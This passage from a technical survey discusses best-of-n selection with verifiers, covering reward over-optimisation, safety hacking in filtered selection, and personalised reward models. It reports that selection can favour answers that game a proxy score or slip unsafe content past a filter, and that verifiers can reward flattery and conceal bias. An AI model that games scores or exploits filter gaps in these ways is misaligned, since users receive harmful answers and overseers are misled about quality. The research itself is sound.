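The verifier scores one chain at a time, while equalized odds is a property of many decisions taken together. For example, every chain might apply the rule "high risk if the defendant has three or more prior charges". No step mentions race. But if police charge one group more often for the same conduct, then among people who won't reoffend, 40% of that group and 20% of the other might have three or more charges. The false positive rates would then be 40% and 20%. Changing the chains' weights can't help, because all 32 chains reach the same conclusion about each defendant.

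Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier is better at catching open stereotyping than at catching bias that shows up only in statistics. They also didn't measure other standards of fairness, such as whether a "high risk" rating means the same probability of reoffending in each group.

Written reasoning may also leave out what drove the decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in hiring, cites earlier evidence that a model's explanation can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its cause. If so, a system that selects strongly for fair-sounding reasoning could favour the chains in which bias is hardest to detect.

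### How selection finds a score's errors

Any verifier scores some answers too highly, and best-of-n sampling becomes more likely to select them as n grows. Suppose one in 1,000 of the generator's answers is bad but gets the top score. Such an answer appears in about 1% of batches of ten, 10% of batches of 100 and 63% of batches of 1,000, and the system returns it whenever it appears. A best-of-1,000 system therefore returns a bad answer 63% of the time, even though the verifier misjudges only 0.1% of the generator's answers. This can happen without anyone attacking the verifier or training the generator on its scores.

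At moderate temperatures, a single high-scoring chain has less influence on a weighted vote. At a temperature of 0.2, a chain with a perfect score has about 4.5 times the weight of one that scores 0.7, so it can't outvote 31 chains that score 0.7, but at 0.01 it easily can.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of them. Then they picked the answer with the highest proxy score from $n$ samples and checked its gold score. As $n$ increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

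For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers differ from the generator's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, it peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues devised the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

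Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they used the proxy as a training reward. The same could happen with the fairness scores that Hall and colleagues suggest using as a training reward in future work.

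Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how hard a system can select with a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a selection strength of $K=d^2$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, stronger selection brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues fitted this law to proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A scorer trained on one user's few comparisons would presumably support only weak selection.

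Both of these studies concern general preferences, as a larger model scores them. Neither tested a safety rule.

### When more samples start to hurt

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that the rise and fall is unavoidable for a wide class of selection methods. They start by ranking the generator's possible answers by proxy score, so that $u=0$ is the lowest-scoring answer and $u=1$ the highest. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at rank $u$, the expected quality under best-of-n is

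$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$. With 64 samples, about half of the returned answers have scores in the top 1%.

According to their theorem, as selection gets stronger, expected quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. Only a rise followed by a fall is reward hacking, so the theorem doesn't show that every imperfect verifier eventually fails.

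The theorem as written covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. For example, a verifier might rank answers so that the lowest-scoring half are all bad, those from there up to the 99th percentile are good, those from there up to the 99.99th percentile are bad, and the few above that are good. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer then changes direction twice, rising from 49% with one sample to 92% with eight, falling to 6% with 500, and rising again to almost 100% with 100,000.

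Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that avoids this problem, in which $V(n)$ can't have more turning points than $Q(u)$. If quality rises with the score up to some rank and falls after it, $V(n)$ has at most one peak, and a developer can stop adding samples when $V(n)$ first falls. If the verifier's errors are more irregular, stopping there may miss a later recovery, and a long improvement may be followed by a decline.

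### Softer selection and tuned sample sizes

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks answer $i$ at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is that answer's score. The fairness vote uses the same weights, with $\lambda=1/\tau$, but soft best-of-n uses them to draw a single answer, so it also works for itineraries and other answers that never match exactly.

Suppose a batch contains 999 good answers that score 0.9 and one bad answer that scores 1. Ordinary best-of-n always returns the bad one. Soft best-of-n returns it 0.3% of the time with $\lambda=10$ and 96% of the time with $\lambda=100$. But a small $\lambda$ also makes the system more likely to return answers that the verifier correctly scored low.

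Khalaf and colleagues propose the HedgeTune algorithm for choosing $\lambda$ or the number of samples. It takes answers with both proxy scores and true scores and finds the setting at which the true score stops improving. They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random for each request. This method comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between getting a high proxy score and staying near the generator's ordinary answers, with only one setting to tune.

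In their first experiment, an artificial one, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and corrupted the highest proxy scores. From around 50 samples, well-tuned soft selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, even when they corrupted only the top 5% of proxy scores.

The second experiment used preference scores from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. Scores from a reward model trained on human preferences were treated as the true scores, and small proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of that model's comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise. Khalaf and colleagues tested each proxy on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning $\lambda$ or the number of samples avoided the decline in the true score. Some proxies conflicted with the true score throughout, and for those it was best to ignore the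 proxy.

There is decent evidence that these methods work on preference scores, but Khalaf and colleagues didn't test a safety rule separately. The need for true scores is also a bigger obstacle for safety. If the dangerous error affects one answer in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 labelled answers contain no example of it, and nothing in those labels would cause the algorithm to limit selection.

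Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n against some of the criticism. They argue that researchers should judge it by how often its answers win a pairwise comparison, since this is closer to how people train and evaluate reward models. By this standard, a well-tuned best-of-n is statistically optimal, and some of the proposed replacements are provably worse. Best-of-n can still suffer from reward hacking, so they propose a variant that provably avoids it. Win rate is a sensible target for many preferences but a poor one for a safety rule, since the winning answer can still break the rule.

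### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A verifier tends to be least reliable on answers unlike those it trained on, and large batches contain more of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Where the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual. The adjusted score is

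$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the original score, $T$ is the reward model's features for request $x$ and answer $y$, $P$ is the small network's prediction, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Training the small network requires typical answers but no verdicts on them, so it is much cheaper than tuning against an oracle.

Yu and colleagues trained the small network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then chose among 512 answers per problem on three benchmarks:

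| Accuracy with 512 samples | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% before declining with more samples, and the penalty did better than stopping at that peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer would have worked better, because the reward model's scores had become misleading and subtracting a penalty only partly corrected them.

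Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the team's examples, a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format had the highest reward score of 1,000 candidates. The penalty dropped it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Favoring familiar-looking answers helps when correct answers tend to share a format, which may not be true of other tasks.

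Yu and colleagues expect their method to carry over to safety but haven't tested it there. It may not, because a harmful answer can look ordinary, such as a politely written scam email. The penalty on unusual answers might also remove ones that a user wants, such as the itineraries a traveller with rare tastes likes best.

### Checking the top of the score range

Best-of-n depends heavily on the highest scores, so a reward model can do well on average and still be unsafe for selecting answers. To check for this, Gui and colleagues label a set of answers and compare the quality of the top-scoring ones with the average. If the top-scoring answers are worse, they cap the number of samples at the value that works best on the labeled set, then test the cap on held-out prompts.

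They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two samples and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as there was more than one sample. One of these was Nemotron-340B, which lost 7.6 points by 32, so a large reward model can also have this problem.

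In the six bad cases, capping the number of samples raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32. Soft selection did equally well. A standard measure, how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, predicted the problem nearly as well as the new diagnostic. The diagnostic's main advantage is showing which sample sizes are at risk.

This is reassuring about ordinary use, but only up to 32 samples. Gui and colleagues point out that a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores is nearly invisible until the system draws around 1,000 samples, so no test with a small number of samples can show that drawing more is safe.

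Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a diagnostic that needs no labels. They picture the selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, right answers tend to win in small batches and wrong ones in large batches. With bell-shaped distributions, the balance tips at roughly

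$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their spreads. If the averages are 1 apart and the spreads are 1.0 and 1.3, this is about 260 samples. Widen the second spread to 1.5 and it drops to seven.

Yano and colleagues' system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far, assumes that the higher-scoring one represents right answers, and stops sampling when it estimates that it has passed $n^*$. They tested it on mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 answers per problem. It improved accuracy and saved samples where reward hacking occurred. In most of their settings, wrong answers did have more widely spread scores than right ones, so they think reward hacking may be common. Gui and colleagues found it to be rare, perhaps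 partly because they drew far fewer samples.

Neither team tested its diagnostic on safety or personal preferences. The first diagnostic could transfer easily if a developer can label enough answers as safe or unsafe. The second would be riskier, because its two groups of scores might reflect something else, such as answer length.

### What happens with safety scores

Selection can make answers safer when the verifier is good and the number of samples is small. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports more than 90% safe responses from a system that chose among ten candidates using both a reward model and a learned safety cost, compared with 60% for an earlier training method called safe RLHF. The two systems also use differently trained generators, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from selection. According to the same paper, when the scores contain errors, drawing more samples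 may no longer lead to the best answer.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides the most direct test of a common arrangement in which a safety filter first removes answers it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring of the rest. If no answer passes the filter, the system abstains. But the filter lets some unsafe answers through, and the reward model may score them highly. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

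Researchers sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a reward model to choose among the answers that passed. They then used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to decide which of the chosen answers were unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference must come from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed.

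With 256 samples, only 1.6% of returned answers were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. The other unsafe answers were chosen over at least one safe answer that had also passed. This seems plausible for harmful requests, where an answer that complies can look more helpful than a refusal.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that a filter's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. If unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extreme reward scores, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, however rarely the filter errs. In a simulated example where 1% of all candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

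The proposed remedy is a form of soft selection that limits how far the system can favour any small group of accepted answers. It bounds the share of returned answers that are unsafe for any number of samples, but the bound can be loose. If 1% of accepted answers are unsafe and the system concentrates its choices as much as if it picked evenly from half of them, the bound guarantees only that at most about 11% of returned answers are unsafe. The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted, and it can return more of them than ordinary selection does. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

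Results from robotics are similar. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that choose among candidate actions by predicted safety and predicted task success. As the number of candidates grew, the robots more often chose actions whose predictions were too optimistic. Soft selection among 75 candidates improved outcomes only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of prediction error.

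## Checking answers against one user's preferences

A general reward model can learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but a single user will probably make only a handful before losing patience. A verifier for that user's preferences therefore needs most of its information from other sources. It can use a description of what the user wants, or it can learn from other users' choices and then adjust to this user.

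### Reading a written preference

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, trained a process reward model, Pers-GenPRM, that receives the user's preference as text. In their main example, a user who isn't comfortable sharing a live location asks for a way to keep family updated. An app that sends a pin on arrival satisfies the stated preference, but it also keeps a log of where the user has been. Li and colleagues think a good verifier should give this suggestion a lower score, because the user probably wants control over what other people know.

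Pers-GenPRM was trained on DeepPref, a dataset of 3,000 simulated pairs of a preference and a question. For each pair, a language model played five experts, including a psychologist and a contrarian, who proposed lines of reasoning about what the user might want. The system dropped weak lines and extended the others. Another model then wrote a critique of every step and scored the step from −1 to 1. Pers-GenPRM learned to write the critique first and then the score.

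Li and colleagues used these scores as a training reward. The generator writes five answers to each question, and the verifier scores every step. Training converts each score $r$ to $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the scores at the same position in the five answers. A step that scores 0.8 where the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.2 gets 1.5, and the generator becomes more likely to write similar steps. A poor step in an otherwise good answer can therefore receive a lower reward without reducing the rewards for the other steps. After training, nothing checks whether a particular answer respects the user's preference.

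A language model judged the answers to 300 test questions:

| Training method | Followed the stated preference | Went usefully beyond it | Risked misleading the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.3% | 75.0% | 34.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 70.3% | 30.7% |
| Pers-GenPRM as reward | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.3% |

The new method followed the user's preferences in three more answers out of 300 than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but five more of its answers risked misleading the user. Differences this small could easily be chance. On PrefEval, a benchmark from another team, the new method followed preferences in 68.8% of cases, against 67.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and its share of misleading answers was 21.0%, against 27.3%. However, the untrained model's share was only 20.3% when it was asked to think about the user's preferences first.

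People also rated the answers in ten-turn conversations on a five-point scale. The new method averaged 3.92 and the next best 3.86. Each turn's average is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests five ratings per turn. If so, the two methods' totals differ by three points over 50 ratings each.

The bigger problem is that nobody asked real users. Some people who won't share a live location would be happy with an arrival pin. The scoring instructions also encourage overreach, since they reserve the top marks for "non-obvious" inferences and give a sensible but obvious one at most 0.69. In one DeepPref example, a user wants to avoid activities that involve animals because of family allergies. The scoring model gave 0.83 to an answer that suggests birdwatching, which involves animals even though watching birds from a distance probably won't trigger an allergy.

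### Borrowing from other users

A user's own choices are better evidence of her preferences than a simulation, but a few choices can't train a whole verifier. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore share most of the verifier between users. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns two scoring functions from everyone's comparisons and gives each user $u$ a personal pair of weights:

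$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y)+w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x,y).$$

The functions it learns have no names, but suppose $\phi_1$ measures how cheap an itinerary is and $\phi_2$ how restful it is. An overnight itinerary scores 3 for cheapness and 1 for rest, and a daytime one scores 1 and 2. With both weights starting at 1, the totals are 4 and 3, and the verifier predicts a 73% chance that the traveller will pick the overnight itinerary, but she picks the daytime one.

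The algorithm now moves each weight in the direction that favours her choice, by an amount that depends on how much the itineraries differ on that function and how wrong the prediction was. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on cheapness falls to $1-0.5\times0.73\times2=0.27$, and the weight on rest rises to $1+0.5\times0.73\times1=1.37$. The daytime itinerary now scores 3.00 and the overnight one 2.17. The new weights also change how itineraries she hasn't seen are ranked. An even cheaper overnight flight, with scores of 4 and 1, would have outscored the daytime one by 5 to 3 under the starting weights, but it now scores 2.44 to the daytime one's 3.00.

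One choice isn't enough to determine her exact weights, though. It fits any weights that value rest more than twice as much as cheapness. And if she chose the daytime flight for its airline, which neither function measures, the verifier has wrongly learned that she hardly cares about price.

The starting weights matter because a new user's weights won't move far from them. During training, Cai and colleagues update the weights on some of a user's comparisons and test them on the others. They then adjust the starting weights and the shared functions so that the same small update would have worked better. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more in this adjustment.

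*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single value. In simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. The simulated users chose exactly as the method assumes, so the method would probably fit real users less well. When the interval is wide, an assistant could ask the user another question before relying on its verifier. To get more from a few comparisons, *PerSPL* (2026) uses them to predict how the user would judge a large pool of unlabelled answers, then trains on both the comparisons and the predictions.

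*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the preferences of similar users more directly. Its verifier reads a few of a user's past comparisons, then writes a description of the user and a scoring scheme for the current question. For one user, it gave the most weight to helpfulness when scoring music recommendations, but added points for openness to philosophical argument on a question about moral responsibility. The system sorts users into 50 groups, each represented by a prototype. It assigns a new user to the group with the nearest prototype, finds the most similar users in that group, and scores the answer by their standards too.

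The final score adds the average under the user's own schemes to the average under those of similar users, so the two count equally. Suppose the traveller's own schemes give a daytime flight 7 and an overnight flight 5, while the schemes of similar travellers give them 5 and 8. The overnight flight wins by 13 to 12, even though her own schemes rate the daytime flight higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the verifier correctly predicts which of two answers a user preferred. They used data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and 720 participants in PRISM, a study that focused on values and controversial topics.

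| Scores combined | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One from the user's own preferences | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user's own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the user's own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user's own, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the user's own, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Including eight similar users helped a little, but including 16 eliminated the whole gain, probably because the extra ones were less like the user. Writing more schemes for the same person and averaging them achieves most of the improvement without similar users.

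### How many comparisons one person has to make

P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A reward model of the same size, trained on everyone's choices and given no information about the individual, scored 67.2%. So with only one or two comparisons, ignoring the user's history would have been more accurate.

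Zhang and colleagues suggest that three choices are the fewest that can show a consistent pattern. That is plausible, but the figures all come from one dataset and each has a standard error of about two points, so three may not be enough on other datasets.

P-GenRM uses three comparisons, far fewer than the 130 labelled itineraries in the earlier example with 32 possible tastes. But it is wrong about 27% of the time on a task where guessing is wrong half the time, whereas the 130 labels guaranteed an error rate of at most 5%.

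Meta Reward Modeling gains less over a single model shared by all users. Cai and colleagues trained it on half of 1,287 PRISM participants and adapted it to the other half, using about three conversations from each person. It correctly predicted 65.2% of the new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for the shared model. On a dataset of summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, it scored 69.6% and the shared model scored 67.8%. Several older personalised methods did worse than the shared model on PRISM because the little they learned about each user was too noisy to help.

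The averages may also hide users for whom the verifier works badly. For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, Meta Reward Modeling was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Luck could explain much of this, although Cai and colleagues treat such users as hard to learn. If the verifier were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%.

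Personalised verifiers may not always use what they have learned about a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a test that gives each user another user's fitted settings before the verifier chooses among 64 candidate answers. On one benchmark, the swap changed the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, so the personal part of the verifier had almost no effect there.

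### Whether higher accuracy leads to better answers

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and one to avoid them. Human raters gave the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5, but their scores for accuracy, relevance and general helpfulness were much closer.

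The best verifier in April 2026 was Gemini 3 Flash, the model that had written the answers. It picked the right answer for 72.4% of questions about arts, 75.9% about lifestyle and 75.5% about society. Because it had no information about the user, these scores mostly reflect how often one person's criteria match what anyone would want, such as practical advice in a clear order. The slightly lower general quality of the rejected answers may also have raised the scores.

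When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. So applying a user's criteria is easy once they are written down, at least when one answer was written to satisfy them, but finding out what they are is much harder. Adding the user's past questions directly to the input made general reward models less accurate on average. The reward models did better when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

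Ma and colleagues then checked whether high scores on the benchmark lead to better answers. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small generator and, separately, to provide the reward for training that generator. A language model judged how well the resulting answers met each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for choosing among answers and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

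These correlations are weak, although Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor. A random ranking of the six models would correlate at least as strongly about a third of the time in the first test and a quarter of the time in the second. The model with the highest benchmark score produced the best answers in both tests, but the model with the lowest score came second in both. Two older benchmarks were even worse predictors, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

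Training on two of the six reward models also made the generator worse at meeting users' criteria. Over-optimisation is a likely cause, especially since Ma and colleagues had removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original generator.

Zhang and colleagues got better results when they used P-GenRM to train a generator with eight billion parameters. Three language models, again standing in for the users, rated how well its answers suited each user, and the average rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 3.16 without this training.

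### When people contradict themselves

A system needs a stable standard to enforce a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Where they had originally called one answer much better, the figure was 74%.

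The accuracy any verifier could reach for people like this depends on how their inconsistency is spread across pairs. If every choice has the same 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference, two choices on the same pair agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, which matches the study, and a verifier that always predicted the usual preference would be right on 80% of choices. If people instead have firm preferences about some pairs and pick at random on the others, the same 68% agreement means that the best possible verifier would be right on only 68%.

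By the same reasoning, the ceiling on accuracy for clear preferences is somewhere between 74% and 85%. A learned verifier in the study correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people it hadn't trained on, so it could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling. The study had only 46 repeated judgments of this kind, too few to narrow that range.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions in PRISM, the dataset that both P-GenRM and Meta Reward Modeling used. It compares ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges, and counts a gap of at least 15 points out of 100 as a conflict. The median participant gave conflicting ratings to 56% of such pairs, but only 20% of all 683 pairs conflicted, which suggests that people with many pairs were more consistent. One participant rated the same friendly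 greeting 10, 50 and 100.

The average gap between these ratings was 24 points. The version of PRISM that Zhang and colleagues used leaves out comparisons where the two answers' ratings differ by less than 10%, but in many of the remaining comparisons the user could have preferred the other answer on another day. An accuracy of 65% on PRISM may therefore be better than it looks.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no preference until asked, and then put one together from whatever comes to mind. An evasive answer about a celebrity might seem balanced one day and cowardly the next. They accept that such a judgment can still be informative. If someone prefers an answer in 75% of contexts, a verifier can reasonably learn that as a weak preference. But a rating of a routine greeting may contain no information.

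Realizability fails if a person gives two different verdicts on the same answer, because no candidate can agree with both. Suppose the traveller contradicts her own standard 20% of the time, and the learner discards any candidate that disagrees with her once. The right candidate then has an 11% chance of remaining after ten of her verdicts.

A learner can instead tolerate some disagreement, but the general guarantee then required about 5,700 labels in the earlier example. If her slips are random, asking each question five times takes fewer labels, and the majority answer would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But few people will answer the same question five times, and repetition doesn't help if she has changed her mind. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed preferences and that most existing datasets record preferences at a single point in time.

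Some contradictions disappear once the verifier takes the situation into account. A traveller might refuse overnight flights before meetings but accept them on holiday. If each of the five traits in the earlier example can differ between work and holidays, the number of candidates rises from 32 to 1,024, but the number of labels needed rises only from 130 to about 200. The developer still has to guess which situations matter.

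### What a system can reasonably enforce

People also leave some of their preferences unstated. A traveller might rule out overnight flights without mentioning 5 a.m. departures. A verifier that applies only her stated rule will accept a 5 a.m. flight, which she may hate. One that infers she wants to sleep will reject it, even though she may be glad to get home sooner. The arrival pin in the example by Li and colleagues raises the same difficulty. We would have to ask the user to know whether accepting it is a soundness error or rejecting it is a completeness error.

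The accuracy figures for P-GenRM, Meta Reward Modeling and Personalized RewardBench all measure how often a verifier picks the answer the user prefers from a pair. To enforce a preference, a developer would need to know how often the verifier accepts an answer that the user would refuse, which these figures don't show.

It therefore seems sensible to treat stated and inferred preferences differently. If the traveller has written "no overnight flights", the assistant can block them, and she can delete the rule if she changes her mind. If the assistant has only guessed that she dislikes early starts, it can rank early flights lower without hiding them, or ask her. The verifier in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, so an assistant could rely on the verifier for those and leave the doubtful ones to the user.

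### Flattery and stereotypes

A verifier trained to predict one user's preferences might learn to score answers higher when they agree with her. Cai and colleagues warn that personal reward models could reinforce a user's biases and narrow the views she sees, but they don't measure either effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cites two benchmarks, PersistBench and OP-Bench, that test whether assistants with access to personal memories flatter their users, but neither tests a personal verifier.

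Verifiers also overvalue answers that mention the user, and there is better evidence for this related fault. In the study with 87 people, each pair contained one answer written with access to the person's memories and one without. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge that could see the same memories chose it 67% of the time, and a pretrained reward model 81%. When researchers told the generator to use personal context wherever possible, people preferred the impersonal answer by 49% to 35%. A system trained on either verifier's scores would probably mention the user's job and hobbies more often than she wanted.

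Training on real choices seems to help. The verifier trained on participants' choices gave lower scores to answers that assumed more about the user than the question justified. But it rewarded answers most for having more headings and being longer, so a verifier can also learn to reward presentation from a person's choices.

Demographic information helps little in predicting preferences. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the age, gender, religion, ethnicity and other details of PRISM participants, its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.0%. Past choices raised it to 56.2%. A developer can therefore leave demographics out to avoid stereotyping and lose little accuracy, although a verifier could still infer some of these traits from what a user writes.

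P-GenRM was also about as accurate for small groups of users as for large ones. Its accuracy was 65.2% averaged over groups and 65.3% overall, though individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%. This is mildly reassuring, but each group consists of people with similar preferences, so the figures can't show whether the verifier makes more mistakes about women or about members of a particular religion. To find out, researchers would have to compare its error rates between demographic groups, as Hall and colleagues did with decisions about defendants.

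## When a user's preference conflicts with a safety rule

A preference verifier and a safety verifier can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a traveller's flight is cancelled and she wants to get home tonight. Draft A books her a late seat through a reseller that nobody at her company has used before. Draft B books the airline's own flight tomorrow morning. The preference verifier scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, while the safety verifier estimates the risk of card theft at 0.3 for A and 0.02 for B. The way the system combines these scores determines which draft she gets.

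### Three ways to combine the scores

The system could require both verifiers to accept. With a minimum preference of 0.5 and a maximum risk of 0.05, only B passes. If the minimum preference is 0.7, neither does.

It could instead add the scores, counting risk as a negative. Draft $i$ then gets

$$p_i-\lambda r_i,$$

where $p_i$ is its preference score, $r_i$ its risk and $\lambda$ the weight on risk. With $\lambda=1$, A wins by 0.60 to 0.58. B wins once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.3/0.28$, or about 1.07. Neither verifier can supply this number, so somebody has to decide how much risk a given amount of satisfaction is worth.

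A fixed weight can also unintentionally treat users differently. In a reward model trained on comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently the user prefers one of them. The gap is about 2.9 for a user who picks that answer 95% of the time and about 1 for a user who picks it 73% of the time. With the same $\lambda$, the more consistent user's preference can outweigh nearly three times as much risk.

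The third method picks the draft with the highest preference score among those below a risk limit. With a limit of 0.05, it picks B, however much the traveller likes A. With a limit of 0.01, neither draft qualifies, so the system has to try again, abstain or use a prepared answer.

Even with a large weight on risk, a weighted sum can pick a draft that breaks the limit when a permitted one is available. With $\lambda=20$, a draft with preference 1.0 and risk 0.06 scores −0.2, and one with preference 0.1 and risk 0.04 scores −0.7, so the sum picks the first even though its risk exceeds the 0.05 limit. The sum can also miss the best permitted draft. If a draft C with preference 0.62 and risk 0.05 is added to the original pair, the limit selects C, but no value of $\lambda$ does, because C beats B only when $\lambda$ is below 0.67 and beats A only when it is above 1.12.

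The limit ignores differences in risk below the threshold. C scores 0.02 higher than B in preference but carries two and a half times the risk. A developer who cares about those differences can apply the limit first and then use a weighted sum on the remaining drafts.

Adding a preference verifier can also make the released answers less safe on average, even when both verifiers must accept each answer. Suppose the safety verifier accepts 100 drafts, of which five are harmful. If the preference verifier accepts all five harmful drafts and 40% of the harmless ones, the harmful share of released answers rises from 5% to about 12%. This closely resembles the safety hacking that Wachi and colleagues found when a reward model chose among answers that had passed a filter.

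### Tracking a safety budget during generation

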